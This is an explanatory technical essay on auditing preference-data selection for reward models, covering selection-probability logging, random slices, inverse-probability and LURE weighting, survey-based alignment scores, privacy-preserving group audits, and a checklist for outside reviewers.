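Labels from randomly chosen people also give the developer something to compare the other labels with. Without them, the developer can test a reward model only on data that the selection rule has already shaped. A full audit has five steps:

1. Record the chance that every candidate had of being selected.
2. Spend part of the budget on comparisons and annotators drawn at random.
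3. Compute selection ratios by group, language and topic.
4. Train one reward model on random data and another on adaptive data, and compare their accuracy for each group.
5. Compare the finished reward model's scores with survey answers from the target population.

The first two steps have to be in place before collection starts, because the developer can't reliably reconstruct the missing information later.

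### Recording the chance of selection

A human label enters the dataset after up to four choices, so its chance of selection is a product:

$$\pi = P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{pair} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{human label} \mid \text{comparison}) \times P(\text{annotator} \mid \text{comparison}).$$

Suppose a rule picks a certain kind of prompt at twice the average rate, but a router sends those prompts to people at only a quarter of the average rate. These prompts are then half as likely as average to get a human label. A developer who logged only the rule's selections would think the data contained too many human labels on these prompts, when it contains too few.

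The log should also include the annotator's identifier and the version of the reward model that scored the pool. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to test whether stressful working conditions change annotators' choices. They note that the available datasets don't reliably identify annotators and often lack records of how tasks reached them.

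Estimating selection probabilities after the data is collected may remove only part of the distortion. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compares a measure of language models' reasoning in correctly answered cases with the same measure in all cases. Weights based on the estimated probability of a correct answer closed 23% of the gap between the two, and a more flexible estimate closed 34%.

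Many selection rules take the highest-scoring candidates, so each candidate's probability of selection is either one or zero. Recording these probabilities doesn't help with correction, because all the selected items get the same weight. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) describes two simple changes. The developer can turn the scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring items are likelier but not certain to be picked, or can pick an item uniformly at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follow the original rule.

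### The random slice and the selection ratios

In the running example, the developer might reserve 200 of the 1,000 labels for the random slice. Drawing them from the whole pool would give about 40 labels from B, enough to measure an accuracy of 75% to within 13 points. Drawing 100 at random from each group instead gives a margin of 8.5 points for each, and weighting A's labels by 1.6 and B's by 0.4 recovers the population average. The developer should spread these draws over the whole collection period, since the people available in the first week may differ from those in the last.

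Chance can't plausibly explain B's selection ratios of 1.67 and 0.56 in the running example, but ratios for small groups need more caution. Under random selection, a group with 2% of the pool would get between about 11 and 29 labels 95% of the time, so its ratio could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.43 by chance alone. An audit of five groups, four languages and ten topics covers 200 combinations, and about ten of them would fall outside their 95% ranges by chance.

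A group can have a high overall ratio and still supply no labels on questions of value, so checking only each group's total does not solve this problem. A sensible compromise is to choose a few combinations of group and topic in advance, such as each group's share of labels on religion or politics. The developer should compute separate ratios for the people who wrote the prompts and the people who labelled them, and leave out pseudo-labels. If the learning curves are known, the developer can then use the audit gap of Cai and colleagues to quantify the difference between two allocations.

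### Weighting the labels

Inverse-probability weighting corrects uneven selection by weighting each label by one divided by its probability of selection. If an item with loss $\ell_i$ is selected with probability $\pi_i$, it contributes $\ell_i/\pi_i$ to the total when selected and nothing otherwise. Its expected contribution is $\pi_i \times \ell_i/\pi_i = \ell_i$, the same as if the developer had labelled the whole pool.

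Suppose the running example's pool contains 10,000 items, 8,000 from A and 2,000 from B. A rule that picks B's items at twice A's rate selects 667 of A's items, or one in 12, and 333 of B's, or one in six. Each selected item from A therefore represents 12 items in the pool, and each selected item from B represents six. Dividing these numbers by ten to make the average weight 1 gives a weight of 1.2 for each selected item from A and 0.6 for each from B.

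Uneven weights make estimates less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 667 weights of 1.2 and 333 of 0.6, this is $1{,}000^2/1{,}080$, or about 926. The table also includes the case where B supplies 111 labels. The leads are for the contested pair, assuming that each group's share of contested items matches the pool.

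| Labels from B | Weights for A and B | Effective sample size | Standard error of B's own estimate | Lead before weighting | Lead after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1,000 | 3.5 points | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 333 | 1.2 and 0.6 | 926 | 2.7 points | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 111 | 0.9 and 1.8 | 926 | 4.7 points | 1.46 | 1.05 |

Over-sampling and under-sampling B lead to the same effective sample size, but B's preferences are estimated much less precisely when it is under-sampled. With 111 labels, B gets its 20% influence back, but the estimate of its members' preferences still rests on 111 people. Reporting only the total of 926 would hide this difference, so each group needs its own figure. The standard errors assume one label per person and a question that splits the group evenly.

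These effective sample sizes also hold only if labels are independent. If each person gives ten labels with a correlation of 0.1, dividing by the factor of 1.9 used for pilot studies reduces the effective sample size of 926 to about 487. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that shared working conditions could make different annotators' labels correlated too, which would reduce the effective sample size further.

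Weighting whole groups restores each group's share of the data but not the mix of items within it. Suppose 250 of B's 333 labels are on contested items, because the selection rule favours items with uncertain predictions, while A's labels match the pool. After weighting, B's labels count as 200, but 150 of those are on contested items, compared with 80 in a representative sample. The first response's lead is then 0.60, even though the groups' shares are correct. Weights based on each item's logged chance of selection restore the lead to 1.05, by giving B's contested labels a weight of 0.32 and its other labels about 1.45.

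The correction becomes unreliable when some items have a very small chance of being selected for labeling. If a rule would never pick B's items on its own, and the developer draws a tenth of the labels uniformly at random, B supplies about 20 labels with a weight of about 10 each. The effective sample size falls to about 377, and the standard error for B rises to 11 points.

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard uses this kind of weighting for pairs of language models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a rule that picks each pair with a known probability, which is higher when one more vote would make the estimate of that pair's win rate much more precise. The Bradley-Terry fit then divides each vote's weight by that probability. In a simulation based on real votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for random selection. For the overall scores,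 the reduction was much smaller, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

Arena (2026), the company that now runs the site, states in its policy that reweighting keeps scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it sets. The claim covers which models the site compares, not who votes. According to the 2024 paper, most users are probably hobbyists and researchers, and weighting pairs of models can't change that. The paper's weighting is also designed to make every pair count equally, which is itself a choice because fitted rewards depend on the mix of comparisons.

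### When correction hurts

Farquhar and colleagues worked out the right weights for the usual form of active learning, where the developer draws items from a fixed pool without putting them back. Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance at that step is not enough, because later draws can represent only what is left of the pool. For a pool of $N$ items and a budget of $M$ labels, their preferred weight for the $m$-th label is

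$$v_m = 1 - \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k_m}\right),$$

where $k_m$ is the item's chance of being picked at that step divided by its chance under random selection, which is one over the number of items left. They call the resulting estimate LURE, for levelled unbiased risk estimator. Under random selection $k_m$ is always 1, and so is every weight. With 10,000 items and 1,000 labels, an item picked at twice the random rate gets a weight of 0.55 on the first draw and 0.5 on the last. At half the random rate, the weights are 1.9 and 2.

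The weighted estimate of a model's loss is unbiased as long as every unlabelled item has some chance of being selected. But training on the weighted loss doesn't always give a better model. Weighting the loss improved a linear regression but made a neural network that classified handwritten digits slightly worse.

Farquhar and colleagues explain this as two errors that cancel. Active learning picks unusually hard items, which makes the unweighted loss too high. A flexible model fits its training items better than new ones, which makes the training loss too low. Removing only the first error can increase the total error. A linear model hardly overfits, so the second error is too small to cancel the first.

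Later work casts doubt on that explanation. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested a type of neural network that overfits very little and so should have benefited from bias correction, but it did not. They suggest that the bias-variance decomposition, which separates a model's systematic error from its sensitivity to the training sample, can explain both this result and the earlier ones.

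Large networks may hardly respond to importance weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that the weights affected an image classifier's predictions early in training but made no visible difference later, probably because a flexible network can eventually fit every image correctly whatever the weights. Adding L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, made the weights matter again.

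Unlike these images, preference data can include opposite answers to the same comparison from members of A and B. No reward model can fit both answers, so the weights determine what it predicts. But if each prompt has only one label, as in much preference data, a large reward model may fit A's answer on one prompt and B's on a similar one. The weights could then have little effect after long training.

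Weighting the training comparisons can make a large difference to a reward model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) learns a weight for each comparison instead of calculating it from the comparison's chance of being selected. The method repeatedly trains a model, estimates how a small change in each weight would affect performance on a chosen target set, and adjusts the weights. The paper applies it to about 155,000 votes from Arena users, with a target set of 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding.

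The loss on separate comparisons from the same field was 0.578, 15% lower than without weights. The unweighted loss must therefore have been about 0.68, hardly better than the 0.69 a model gets by guessing, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Driss and colleagues also found that the method did much worse with a lookahead of only a few training steps, and suggest this may partly explain earlier negative results.

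This doesn't establish that selection weights would help as much, because the learned weights are optimized directly for performance on the target set. As with influence scores, the developer also has to decide whose choices go into the target set, because a set from A alone would tend to reduce the weight of B's labels where B disagrees with A.

The case for weighting is much clearer for measurement than for training. The model is already fixed, so overfitting can't offset the sampling bias, and Farquhar and colleagues see little downside to using LURE. A developer should therefore weight every audit estimate, but treat weighted training as an option to test.

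### Comparing random and adaptive training

To run the test, a developer trains three reward models on the same number of labels: one on random data, one on adaptive data, and one on the adaptive data with weights. All three should start from the same language model, and the developer should repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance. The test labels must be random ones that none of the models trained on, and each group's labels must come from its own members, not from a mixed panel.

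The difference between models can then show who gains from adaptive selection. An overall gain of two points could combine a four-point gain for A with a six-point loss for B, because $0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 6 = 2$. Accuracy can also stay the same when the predicted split shifts, so the developer should report log loss as well.

Small audits will detect only large harms. If two models rank the responses differently in a fifth of B's 100 test comparisons, the margin of error on their difference in accuracy is about 9 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 850 comparisons from B, nearly as many labels as the example's whole budget. Finding "no significant difference" in the smaller test is therefore only weak evidence that B has not lost out.

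Model predictions can reduce the number of human labels needed. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, apply LURE weights to this adjusted loss:

$$\ell_i - \lambda\big(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R\big).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss measured with the human label, $\tilde\ell_i$ is the loss measured with a pseudo-label, and $\tilde R$ is the average pseudo-label loss over the whole pool. The term in brackets averages to zero over the pool, so wrong pseudo-labels don't bias the estimate, though they can make it less precise. If the two kinds of loss vary equally and the developer sets $\lambda$ to 1, the variance falls by 60% when the correlation between the weighted estimates is 0.8, but rises by 60% when it is 0.2.

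The same $\lambda$ could therefore improve the estimate for A, whose choices the language model predicts well, and worsen the one for B. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 is safer, since the variance then rises by only 5% at a correlation of 0.2. The method did well on numerical tables and images, but the researchers didn't test it on preferences.

### Comparing the reward model with survey answers

The random slice covers only people the developer has recruited. Surveys can reach a wider population, and *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) shows how to compare their results with a reward model's scores. The reward model scores each possible answer to a survey question. The method then gives each answer a share proportional to the exponential of its score and compares that with the share of people who chose the answer.

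For questions whose $N$ answers have a natural order, the alignment score is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

averaged over the questions. $W$ measures how far answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, counting each step along the scale as 1. A score of 1 is a perfect match. With two answers, $W$ is simply the difference in shares. On the contested pair, a fitted lead of 1.05 gives the first response a share of 74%, while 90% of A and 10% of B choose it. The score is 0.84 for A, 0.36 for B and 1.00 for the population as a whole, so a perfect overall score can hide a very poor one for a minority.

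Elle tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans and on PRISM. For PRISM, which uses a different distance measure, alignment with participants overall ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. These scores varied more between models than between groups, but the models often agreed on which groups they matched better. On the Pew questions, they came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well, but matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views relatively badly.

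Agreement between models varied by trait, so the evidence for a shared bias is good for some traits and weak for others. On a scale where 1 means two models rank the groups identically and 0 means no relationship, the average was 0.91 for income, 0.83 for political party and 0.80 for age, but 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship.

The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would leave all rankings unchanged but raise A's score on the contested pair from 0.84 to 0.99 and lower B's from 0.36 to 0.21. A model that is nearly indifferent between answers will seem closest to groups whose members are evenly spread across the options, which might explain part of the poor match with people at the political extremes. A reviewer can check this by scoring a hypothetical model that gives every answer the same share.

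Elle then tried to steer the models towards particular groups by adding information to the prompt. One version described a person, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third stated the group through a question and answer. All three had small effects (effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15), and most models matched the target groups better without the added information. In a separate test on stereotypes, steering made two models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely.

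So a developer can't count on a prompt to correct skewed preference data. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better, especially if their training data describes the annotators.

A reward model can match survey answers poorly because of the underlying language model, the recruited annotators or the candidate responses, as well as the selection rule. Running the survey test on both the random and the adaptive models helps isolate the rule's effect. Survey questions are unlike most requests to an assistant, so this test works best as a supplement to the random slice.

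### What weights cannot repair

Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that their estimate then leaves out exactly what those items would have contributed. Suppose a rule never selects B's contested items, which make up 8% of the pool. If the reward model gives the first response a 74% chance on every contested item, its average loss on B's contested items is 1.79 bits. The audit's estimate for the whole pool would be 0.47 bits, when the true loss is 0.61. To fix this, the developer has to change the rule or label some of the missing items separately.

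Reweighting the labels also can't make up for responses that nobody generated. If every reply to a grieving user is secular, giving a religious annotator's label ten times the weight fits the model more closely to that person's preferences among secular replies. A reviewer can check for this by reading a random sample of the candidate responses, including those the selection rule didn't choose.

The same limit applies to people the developer never recruited. Suppose half of B's members don't speak English and so can't take the job. If 10% of the English speakers and 50% of the others prefer the first response, the true figure for B is 30%. Any weight applied to B as a whole treats the English speakers as representative of the whole group, so the estimate stays at 10% however many labels they give. The survey test may reveal this gap, but the developer can close it only by recruiting people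 from the half that was left out.

### Auditing with less personal data

Auditing a reward model by annotator group requires personal information, such as religion or political views, that could harm annotators if it leaked. Pang and colleagues warn that collecting this information about more people raises the risk of a leak. The risk is greater in preference data because the same records contain people's conversations.

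Letting annotators describe themselves is the least intrusive way to start. They can choose which questions to answer, use their own words and decline without losing work, and nobody else has to guess their identity. But people who decline may differ from those who answer, so the audit should report them as a separate category instead of dropping them. If 30% of annotators decline, a selection ratio based on the other 70% could be badly wrong.

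Outside reviewers rarely need individual records. The developer can store personal details separately from the conversations, run the calculations internally, and publish only totals. Even totals can identify someone when a category contains few people, so developers often have to merge or withhold small categories. With 1,000 labels in 200 categories, each category averages only five labels, and most might have to be merged or withheld. This would often hide the minorities the audit was meant to check.

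Annotators can also add deliberate noise when they report their group. Suppose each person reports their true group with a probability of 75% and the other group otherwise. If B's true share is $s$, its expected reported share is $0.25 + 0.5s$, so a reported 35% implies a true share of about 20%. Nobody can be sure of an individual's group from their report, but the noise also raises the standard error of B's estimated share from 1.3 to 3.0 percentage points in a sample of 1,000 people. The estimate is still precise enough to detect a rise from 20% to 33%, but not a small shift.

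Other methods do without most group labels. Pang and colleagues, for example, reject an update if it lowers accuracy on a validation set too much. They also review methods that guess group membership from other traits or protect whichever cases have the highest loss. Guessing creates sensitive data that annotators never agreed to provide, and high-loss cases may just be careless answers.

In *Active Fairness*, Atighehchian presents BALD's independence from group labels as an advantage because developers often don't know the source of a bias. That is a good reason to use such a rule, but it still needs an audit, and nobody can confirm that it treated groups fairly without knowing who belongs to them. The best compromise is probably to audit it with a small set of volunteers who agree to share their details, and to protect that data well.

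Arena removes personal and sensitive data before sharing votes, which protects visitors but limits what outsiders can learn about who voted.

### A checklist for an outside reviewer

Since developers disclose so little about their annotators, a reviewer will usually have to request most of this:

- A written statement of the target population and how much weight each group should have.
- The logged chance of selection for every candidate, including those the rule didn't pick, and the share with a chance of zero.
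- The size of the random slice, how the developer drew it, and proof that its test labels stayed out of training.
- Selection ratios against both the pool and the target population, for prompt writers and annotators separately, with results for contested topics.
- The largest weight, and the number of people and the effective sample size for each group.
- Accuracy and log loss for each group under random, adaptive and weighted training, with margins of error.
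- Survey results for the random and adaptive models, alongside the score for giving every answer an equal share.
- A random sample of candidate responses, to check for missing viewpoints.
- The number of annotators who declined to describe themselves, and the rules for merging or withholding small categories.
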